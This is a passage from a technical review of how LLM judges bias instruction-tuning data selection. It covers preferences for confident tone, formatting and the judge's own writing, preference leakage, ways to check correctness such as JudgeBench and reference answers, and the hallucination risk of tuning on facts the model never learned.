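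| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 biased answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 biased answers | 8.79 | 7.99 |

The biased answers helped less than the clean ones according to GPT-4o, but JudgeLM, a smaller model trained to grade, ranked them in the opposite order. The gap also nearly disappeared once the training set included 1,000 ordinary examples. The result suggests that high grades don't guarantee good training data. It provides no evidence about confidence, which was not among the 11 traits.

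The evidence on tone therefore comes mostly from studies of grading. EMBER, CALM, JudgeBiasBench and *Judging the Judges* tested judges but did not select training data or train a student on it. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on ChatGPT's answers and it sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, which suggests that a student would copy a change in tone if selection produced one. But Gondara and colleagues found that students trained on judge-selected data used markdown only slightly more often than students trained on random data.

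A pool may also contain few hedged answers to begin with. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models favored decisiveness and rarely hedged, and such models wrote most of these pools. Suppose 5% of a pool's answers hedge, and a judge keeps 18% of the plain answers but only 9% of the hedged ones. Hedged answers then make up 2.6% of the kept set, so the share of examples that show the student how to express doubt falls by about half, while the average tone barely changes. Counting common hedges in the pool and in the kept set would measure this drop directly.

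### When a plain tone is right

A judge is sometimes right to mark down a hedge. One EMBER answer expresses doubt about whether 53 is the first prime after 50, and a student model gains nothing by imitating that doubt. The better goal is calibration, meaning that expressed confidence matches the chance of being right, so answers given with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time.

This is a good objection to treating every lost hedge as damage, but it doesn't justify a judge that penalizes all hedges alike. A judge that rewarded calibration would be more lenient toward a wrong answer that admits doubt than toward one that sounds certain. In EMBER, GPT-4o rejected 88.6% of GPT-4's hedged wrong answers and 83.3% of its confident wrong answers. GPT-4o was told to judge only correctness, so this isn't a full test of calibration, but many selection prompts also leave calibration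 out.

Judges can probably handle confident tone better if asked to assess it. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick assigned "almost certain" a higher probability than "unlikely", with sensible gradations between. A researcher could have a judge estimate how sure each answer sounds, then compare the estimates with a separate check of the facts. The matched-pair check is also more informative when researchers report flips separately for right and wrong answers.

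The hedges should also match the student model's knowledge, which may differ from the writer's. GPT-4 may be right to state an obscure date without hedging, but a 7-billion-parameter student that imitates the tone may do the same with dates it hasn't learned.

### Changing the prompt or the judge

The simplest remedy for layout bias is to strip the markdown before grading and restore it for training. This works less well for code and tables, where layout carries meaning. Asking the judge to reason step by step also helped somewhat in *Judging the Judges*, where Claude's preference for markdown fell from +0.68 to +0.49.

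Yin and colleagues tried warning the judges about each bias in the prompt. A warning about citations raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Warnings about assertive phrasing raised accuracy by about four points for gpt-oss and Gemma, but warnings about formatting slightly lowered it for all three judges. Having the judge critique its own verdict worked better than a warning for formatting, but it fixed only 28 of Claude's 106 citation errors, while the warning fixed 62. The judge often identified a source as fabricated and still labeled its original verdict unbiased.

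These gains may overstate the benefit, because the suspicious trait always appeared in the wrong answer. A judge that simply learned to distrust citations would score higher on this test but drop well-sourced answers from a real pool.

Researchers can also train the judge on contrast pairs, in which the worse answer has the style that tempts the judge. OffsetBias (2024) adds such pairs to a judge's ordinary training data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues instead generate worse answers with specific biases and train the judge to reject them. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that writes its verdicts, the model flipped 20.7% of its correct verdicts after ordinary training, 20.5% with OffsetBias and 10.8% with the newer method. But the newer method lowered agreement with the reference verdicts on all four general benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

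The newer judge was also more accurate on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). If it had learned to ignore style, the two figures should be about equal. It may instead have learned to treat an assertive tone or attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer. Before using such a judge to select data, a researcher should also add the tone or formatting to good answers, and count how many the judge accepted without it but rejects with it.

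## Checking for the judge's own way of writing

Besides favoring features that any writer might use, such as hedges, bullet points and long paragraphs, a judge may favor its own writing. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade text from itself or its model family higher than equally good text from elsewhere. If a pool has several writers and only the highest-scoring examples are kept, even a mild self-preference could produce a training set written mostly by the judge's model family.

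A test for a judge's bias toward its own writing needs to compare equally good answers, because a strong judge's own answers may deserve to win. If GPT-4 picks its own answer over a much smaller model's nine times out of ten, all of those choices may be correct. How often a judge picks its own answers is therefore, alone, weak evidence of bias.

### Separating favoritism from quality

To control for quality, a researcher can have other graders score all the answers and keep only pairs with nearly equal scores. The judge then chooses between its own answer and someone else's. A fair judge should pick its own about half the time.

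The researcher can also start from an answer key or human verdicts, and compare the judge's mistakes in the two directions:

error bias = P(judge picks its own | the other is better) − P(judge picks the other | its own is better)

Suppose a judge wrongly picks its own answer in 30 of 100 pairs where the other answer is better, and wrongly picks the other answer in 12 of 100 pairs where its own is better. Its error bias is the difference between these rates, 18 percentage points. A judge can't raise this figure just by writing better answers, because each rate covers only pairs with the same correct verdict.

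Paraphrasing helps to show whether a judge prefers an answer for its style. A separate model rewrites both answers, keeping the content but changing the rhythm, layout or word choice. If the preference shrinks, the judge was probably responding to style.

### Does a judge favor text it can recognize?

Self-preference had already appeared in early tests of language-model judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied it directly, asking whether judges favor their own text because they can recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. Each model then compared its summaries with the others', seeing every pair in both orders.

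Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries, but they compared the models' judgments with each other. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If the two judges agreed about quality, these figures would add up to 100%. The real figures added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

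This suggests favoritism, but random error can have the same effect. Suppose GPT-4's summaries really are better 70% of the time. If GPT-4 judges correctly and GPT-3.5 picks at random, they prefer their own summaries 70% and 50% of the time, which adds up to 120% without any favoritism. The weaker judges were erratic. GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs when the order of the summaries changed, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

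GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other sources 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and across the differently trained versions, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also preferred whichever summary was labeled as theirs, even when the label was false, though this effect wasn't clear on CNN/DailyMail. Researchers should therefore keep model names out of the judge's prompt and the answers.

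### Twenty models judging their own answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers of equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, which cost $77.81. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three people sorted half of the answers by quality, and they agreed with this classification for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult.

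Each model then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer both times (ρ), and how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both (ρ₀). Self-preference is the difference:

β = ρ − ρ₀

| Judge | Chose its own (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Difference (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
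| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 were poor judges in general, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the two scores were at least 2.5 points apart. But among the other 13, six still favored their own answers and four favored other models' answers, so skill at judging didn't guarantee neutrality.

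Subtracting the baseline corrects only for inconsistent verdicts, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes a judge's general tastes in style and length. The baseline includes every outside pair twice, with each answer designated once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, whatever style the judge prefers. If most judges prefer the layout of LongCat's answers, LongCat would get a high β even without a special preference for its own text. Claude's low figure could likewise mean that its answers lack something judges usually reward. Measuring how often the other judges chose LongCat's answers from the same pairs would help distinguish a shared taste from a preference for its own text.

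The scores that define "equal" may also be biased. Yang and colleagues meant to exclude relatives of the two scoring models, but Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, some of Gemma's answers in the "equal" pairs would be worse than the ones they were paired with, and Gemma's real self-preference would be larger than the table shows.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a student model trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback instructions. They trained one copy of the pretrained Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

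Write WR(i, j) for the win rate of student i according to judge j, where student i learned from model i's answers. The preference leakage score for two models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

AVG(i, j) = ½ · [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)]

If each student wins 60% of the time according to the judge that taught it and 40% according to the other judge, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. If both judges give each student the same win rate, the score is zero.

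For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%, so those two judges showed almost no favoritism relative to each other. Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, which may simply have had different preferences from the other two. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't show which judge is closer to what people prefer.

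The effect also depends on how closely the writer and the judge are related. These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral students:

| Relation between the writer and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
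| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's style passed through an intermediate model and still had nearly its full effect. A researcher who avoids GPT-4o's answers but uses text from a model trained on them therefore gains little. Changing to another model in the same family reduced the score by more than half. Some of the drop in the last row may come from random error, because the judges there were older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and erratic verdicts pull win rates toward 50%. The score also rose with the share of training data that the related model wrote, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

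Judges asked to identify a related student model's answers were right 30% to 53% of the time. Yet BERT, a small language model, learned to tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The students' answers therefore carried consistent marks of their teachers, which could influence a judge even when it couldn't identify the source.

Li, Sun and colleagues reduced the leakage by having Qwen3-8B paraphrase the students' answers to remove stylistic features before judging. For GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% at best. Style therefore explains a good part of the leakage, but much of it remained after the paraphrasing.

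### When one family writes, selects and evaluates

For AlpaGasus, OpenAI models wrote the training answers (text-davinci-003), selected among them (ChatGPT) and judged the resulting students (GPT-4). Whether this overlap causes leakage that favors AlpaGasus depends on the baseline. The random baseline was also trained on text-davinci-003's answers, so any preference GPT-4 has for that model's style should help both students about equally. AlpaGasus could still benefit if ChatGPT and GPT-4 prefer the same kinds of answers within the pool.

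Leakage is a greater risk in comparisons between pools. When GPT-4 compares a student trained on Alpaca with one trained on LIMA's mostly human-written answers, only the Alpaca student has learned from an OpenAI model, so GPT-4 may favor it. But when Zhao and colleagues' longest-answers student beat the LIMA student, Google's PaLM 2 agreed with GPT-4, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

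Selection from a merged pool can also change the mix of writers in the training data. If a GPT judge keeps more GPT-written answers than the random baseline contains, and another GPT model evaluates the students, self-preference affects both selection and evaluation. The student trained on the selected data could then win even if the selected answers were no better. Using an evaluator from an unrelated model family would remove much of that advantage, but the training set would still have the same mix of writers.

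### Can selection alone pass on a judge's traits?

In the main leakage experiment, the models wrote the training answers instead of selecting them. A smaller test by Li, Sun and colleagues is closer to selection. They first tuned a model on human-written data, then had GPT-4o and Gemini pick the better of two answers to each instruction. DPO training on those choices produced a leakage score of 5.2%, about a fifth of the score when the same models wrote the answers.

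That suggests a judge's choices alone can transfer some of its preferences, but the evidence is thin. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. With examples in the prompt and no training, it was −2.7%, so a few points in either direction may be noise. The test chose the better of two answers, which has a selection intensity of about 0.56. Keeping the top 10% of a pool has an intensity of 1.76, so a strict cut could transfer more. But the test also used DPO, which trains the model away from the rejected answer. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't do that, so it could transfer less.

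Results from Gondara and colleagues' student models give some evidence against a large effect. DeepSeek selected the students' training data, so if it had a strong preference that other models don't share, the DeepSeek judge should have found larger gains than the other judges. Judges from other companies found similar gains.

These results don't settle the question. A direct test would start with a pool of examples from writers unrelated to either judge. Each judge would select the same number of examples, and the researcher would train one student on each set. The researcher would then compute each student's leakage score with both judges. A third student, trained on random examples, would show whether either judge's selection had helped.

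### Human and machine text in one pool

A mixed pool raises a broader problem, because judges from different companies could all favor machine-written text over human text. All three judges in Panickssery et al. showed their strongest self-preference against the human summaries. They also tended to give the human summaries lower scores when grading summaries one at a time, except for GPT-3.5 on XSUM. There were no human ratings to check these scores against, so the human summaries may have deserved them.

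Grades for instruction-tuning data don't show a consistent penalty for human-written answers. AlpaGasus's threshold passed 20% of Dolly's human-written answers and 18% of Alpaca's machine-written ones, but the two pools have different instructions, so these figures don't compare the writers directly. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison by having GPT-4 grade samples of 100 answers from each writer. On LIMA's instructions, the human answers averaged 4.14 for correctness and GPT-3.5's averaged 4.16. On programming questions from Stack Exchange, the human answers scored higher, 3.70 against 3.45. So a judge that grades each answer separately may treat human text fairly, at least when the human answers are good.

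Losing human-written text would matter most for tasks that people still do better than models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean one. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. For tasks like these, a judge that favored machine-made work would remove some of the best examples in a pool.

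### The case for a uniform style

SCAR argues the opposite, that selecting for one way of writing can be useful. LIMA's creators had sought a uniform style by hand, and Li, Hua and colleagues wanted to know how much that uniformity contributed. They compared human answers with a model's rewrites of them, which kept the content, and with answers the model wrote without seeing the human ones. They trained CodeLlama-7B on 944 Stack Exchange examples and Llama-3-8B on 407 from LIMA.

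| Who wrote the answers | Correctness grade, code | Code correct on first try | Correctness grade, LIMA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.70 | 26.56% | 4.14 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting people | 3.70 | 29.82% | 4.00 | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5, unaided | 3.45 | 31.00% | 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Llama 2 13B, unaided | 1.70 | 26.42% | 3.48 | 6.22% |

The code results are hard to attribute to a judge's preferences, because the test runs the programs that the trained models write. GPT-3.5's rewrites had the same correctness grade as the human answers but varied much less in vocabulary and phrasing, and the model trained on them programmed better. Li, Hua and colleagues conclude that consistency helps when quality is similar. The machine-written answers were also more predictable to a language model, so ease of learning could be part of the cause. Llama 2's answers were also consistent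 but often wrong, and a model trained on them programmed no better than one trained on the human answers.

On AlpacaEval, the student trained on Llama 2's LIMA answers had the highest win rate, even though those answers had the lowest correctness grade of the four sets. The judge was Llama 3 70B, a newer model from the same family. The lead over the student trained on GPT-3.5's answers is too small to establish leakage, but a researcher who saw only the win rates would have chosen the least accurate data.

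SCAR turns these findings into a scorer R, a small model that learns to rank GPT-3.5's unaided answers above its rewrites, and the rewrites above the human originals. For each such pair, with yᵃ meant to rank above yᵇ, the loss is

max(0, α − R(x, yᵃ) + R(x, yᵇ))

This is zero once yᵃ leads by the margin α. Training uses a pair only if a judge has graded both answers above a quality threshold. The scorer is deliberately trained to prefer a model's way of writing.

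SCAR selected useful data. StarCoder-15.5B averaged 40.14 on tests of working code after training on 2,500 selected examples, compared with 37.85 for the published model trained on all 13,000. OLMo-7B's AlpacaEval win rate was 5.64% with 5,000 selected examples, compared with 3.86% for the published model trained on 320,000, and the models trained on selected data also averaged higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The published models may differ from the new ones in training settings as well as data. In the more controlled experiments, SCAR generally did better than random selection and ChatGPT-style grades, though choosing the longest answers worked about as well on machine-written general data.

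The benefit has limits. When GPT-3.5 wrote every answer in a pool, SCAR usually came within one to three points of other methods, since there was little variation left to remove. When the researchers trained the scorer on Llama 2 13B's answers without the quality threshold, it tended to select answers that were consistent in style but wrong or unhelpful.

A judge's self-preference could accidentally give a training set the same consistency, so finding self-preference doesn't prove that the selected data is worse. But self-preference doesn't require answers to meet a quality threshold, and it makes the judge's style the default without anyone choosing it. A researcher who wants a uniform style can get it by rewriting good answers, including human ones, and checking that the rewrites preserve their content.

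### Survival by source

The simplest check is to record who wrote each example and count how many the judge keeps from each source. In the invented example below, two judges, one from model family A and one from family B, each keep 1,000 answers from a pool of 10,000. The last column shows an estimate of what people would keep, based on blind grades for a sample from each source.

| Source | In the pool | Judge A keeps | Judge B keeps | People would keep |
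|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 150 (5.0%) | 150 (5.0%) | 270 (9.0%) |
| Family A | 4,000 | 600 (15.0%) | 400 (10.0%) | 420 (10.5%) |
| Family B | 3,000 | 250 (8.3%) | 450 (15.0%) | 310 (10.3%) |

Each judge keeps more of its own family's answers than the other judge does. With survival rates in place of win rates, the leakage formula gives 20% for family A and 29% for family B, an average of about 24%. The judges agree about the human answers, so only the human grades suggest that both judges undervalue them. With 300 graded answers per source, a survival rate of 9% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gap of four points is probably real but should be checked with a larger sample. As with length, the researcher should also make the comparison within each type of task.

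Combining judges from several families would reduce the favoritism toward A and B, but only if the judges have different preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different companies and had almost no leakage relative to each other, so averaging those two might change little. Averaging the judges' rankings is safer than averaging their grades, since judges use the same scale differently. Averaging cannot remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for machine-written text.

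Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had four judges with strong self-preference choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the other three judges' by less than 20% on average. Li, Sun and colleagues tested remedies on pairs in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4, using human verdicts to compute the error bias. The bias stayed about the same with a debiasing prompt (18.3, compared with 17.8 without one) and with paraphrasing (18.7). Adjusting the judge's outputs with a separate calibration set lowered it to 7.3.

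A source quota addresses the problem without changing the judge. In the invented pool, keeping the top 10% from each source would give 300 human answers, 400 from family A and 300 from family B. Equal rates are unfair if one source really is worse, so a researcher with human grades could instead use the counts in the last column, which are 270, 420 and 310.

Even with a quota, the judge may choose the human answers that read most like its own. A researcher can test for this by training a small classifier, like the one Li, Sun and colleagues trained, to tell the judge's writing from human writing, then running it on human answers left out of its training. If it misclassifies 10% of the human answers in the pool as the judge's but 25% of those the judge kept, the judge is probably selecting for its own style.

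## Checking whether the selected answers are correct

The selected answers can be longer, more confident in tone and closer to the judge's own prose than the full pool, and still include fewer wrong answers. Researchers can only find out by checking the answers against something other than the judge's grades. Changes in a student model's MMLU score, such as those under AlpaGasus and IFD, are only indirect evidence, because they also depend on how much data the student trained on.

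### Fewer errors and longer answers at once

Take an invented pool of 10,000 examples. Half have long answers and half have short ones, and 20% of the answers in each half are wrong. A judge keeps them at these rates:

| Type of answer | In the pool | Share kept | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 |
| Long, wrong | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Short, right | 4,000 | 15% | 600 |
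| Short, wrong | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 25.3% | 2,530 |

Selection lowers the error rate from 20% to 13%, leaving 330 wrong answers in the kept set, and raises the share of long answers from 50% to 75%. The judge therefore selects for both correctness and style, but a researcher who measured only errors or only length would find just one of these effects.

Testing whether a judge puts style over correctness therefore requires measuring the effect of each. Here the judge kept 27.5% of right answers and 16.5% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.7. It kept 38% of long answers and 12.6% of short ones, a ratio of 3.0. Length affected the selection more than correctness did, and a long wrong answer was twice as likely to be kept as a short right one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly measures a judge's accuracy separately from its sensitivity to length and position.

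Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length also helps. Among short answers, the judge kept right ones five times as often as wrong ones, but among long answers only 1.3 times as often. Long answers account for 300 of the 330 remaining errors. If the researcher kept all 630 short answers and a random 630 of the long ones, long answers would again make up half the set and the error rate would fall to about 10%, but the set would be half its current size.

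### Right and wrong answers in the same style

Measuring how well a judge recognizes correct answers requires pairs that differ in little else. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, built such pairs. They argue that a judge should first ask whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the reply "1+1=2" is true but ignores the question, so they rank it below "Barcelona". (A researcher selecting training data would want neither, which a ranking alone doesn't reveal.)

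Tan and colleagues took hard questions with answer keys, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both, the styles are similar and a judge can't favor its own answer over another model's. The benchmark has 350 pairs. Judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. These are some of the original scores, in percent:

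| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That description is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed afresh each time would have to guess right in both orders and would score only 25%. But GPT-4o, a popular judge at the time, still failed on almost half the pairs.

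The two reasoning models did much better on code and logic than on knowledge. Thinking for longer can expose a bug, but it probably can't supply a fact the model never learned. Many examples in general-purpose pools depend on such facts.

Newer results use a different measure, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

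*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench using κ, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini came 16th with a κ of 0.372. If the right answer comes first in half of the pairs, chance agreement is 50%, and a κ of 0.372 means the judge was right about 69% of the time. By the same conversion, the average judge was right about 76% of the time. These figures leave out ties, so they aren't directly comparable with the original scores.

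Current judges can be nearly perfect on easier material. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded with 100% accuracy under two prompts and 98% under a longer one. The prompt mattered much more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 99.6% to 82.3% under the longer prompt, mostly because it rejected answers it had accepted before.

A judge can have no length preference and still be inaccurate. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares embeddings instead of writing a verdict. Over all the pairs, it chose the longer answer 47.6% of the time, so it had almost no preference for length. But it was right on only 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs, which is no better than chance. A strong language model scored between 61.5% and 86.8% on the same set of benchmarks.

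### Questions the judge can't answer itself

On JudgeBench, models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the same problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined this connection question by question.

Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and human annotators (the same professionals, for the finance questions) marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then graded answers one at a time for correctness. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured by κ and split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

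| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's grades were only slightly better than chance on questions it had gotten wrong. Giving it a correct reference answer raised its κ to 0.81. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, could grade better with references than GPT-4o did without them.

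The reference answer has to be right, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' κ was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human-written one, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer after people had verified it. κ fell to 0.21 when people had edited the reference to make it wrong. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Many selection studies use MT-Bench to test their student models.

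Like most selection prompts, the one in AlpaGasus has the judge grade each example without a reference answer. When the judge can't work out the correct answer itself, its grade probably depends more on features it can assess, such as detail and tone. If the judge and the model that wrote the pool's answers tend to get similar questions wrong, the judge will also be least reliable where the pool has the most errors.

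### Correcting ratings without an answer key

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, try to repair a judge's ratings without knowing the right ones. Their method, DS2, describes the judge's errors with a matrix:

T(i, j) = P(the judge gives rating j | the true rating is i)

For a perfect judge, the matrix T would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. To estimate T, Pang and colleagues assume that an example and its two nearest neighbors in embedding space deserve the same rating. Any disagreement among the three ratings must then come from the judge, and the frequency of each combination of ratings is enough to solve for T.

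If an example is rated 5 and both its neighbors are rated 2, the 5 is suspect. DS2 uses T to estimate how many of the judge's 5s are wrong, finds the ones that differ most from their neighbors' ratings, and changes those to the rating their neighbors suggest. It then ranks the pool by corrected rating and breaks ties in favor of unusual examples.

Pang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, which combined FLAN, WizardLM, Alpaca, OpenAssistant and Dolly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these examples and averaged its scores on five tests with answer keys.

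| Judge | AlpaGasus | Deita | DS2 without correction | DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Training on a random 10,000 examples gave a score of 57.4, and training on the full pool gave 57.7. DS2 did better than both with every judge, and the correction itself added 0.4 to 1.2 points. Since no language model graded these tests, a preference shared between judges can't explain the gains. The gains came mostly from tests other than MMLU. On MMLU, the DS2 students scored 63.3 to 64.0 and the untuned model scored 64.1.

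Selecting the longest examples averaged only 50.4, but almost all of the shortfall came from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, where it scored 23.0 against 61.1 for random selection. On the other four tests, the longest examples averaged 57.2 and the random ones 56.5.

DS2 assumes that texts with similar embeddings deserve similar ratings, and this assumption is weakest for factual errors. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" have very similar embeddings but deserve different ratings. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their ratings also cover qualities such as rarity, and that the effect of a few bad neighbors averages out. DS2 is also unlikely to detect a consistent bias. If a judge overrates every long answer by a point, and long answers mostly have long neighbors, the neighbors' ratings will agree and DS2 won't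 correct them.

In one misrating that Pang and colleagues print, a judge gave a 5 to a response that falsely claimed Donald Trump had not been shot, in reply to a question about his 2024 injury. In another, the judge gave a 5 to a one-line sentence about a canoe, and a person lowered the rating to 3 for "lacking detail". Correcting a judge toward human ratings can therefore increase its preference for detail.

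### Right answers that the student doesn't know

Training on correct answers can also make a student model less accurate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of tuning data that contains true facts the pretrained model never learned.

They used Google's PaLM 2 and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then trained the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

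The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set. With a training set of only unknown facts, accuracy was 37.5% when the researchers stopped training at the best point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the model had known firmly before training, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

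Removing the unknown examples prevented most of this damage, and so did stopping early, usually after 5 to 10 passes. Small selected sets may be at greater risk because they often get more passes than large pools (Zhao and colleagues used 15). Keeping only the facts a model knows best isn't ideal either, since training on facts the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy at the best stopping point, compared with 43.6% for facts it got right some of the time.

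The effect also appears in ordinary instruction tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on facts outside the training set fell 7.4 points from its peak. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's own earlier predictions limited the fall to 1.7 points and slightly raised the AlpacaEval score. The penalty is part of training, so researchers can use it with any selection method.

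*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes the selection instead. Its method, NOVA, has the pretrained model answer each instruction several times. An example counts as familiar if those answers agree with each other and many of them mean the same as the answer in the pool. NOVA then averages each example's familiarity rank with its quality rank from a reward model.

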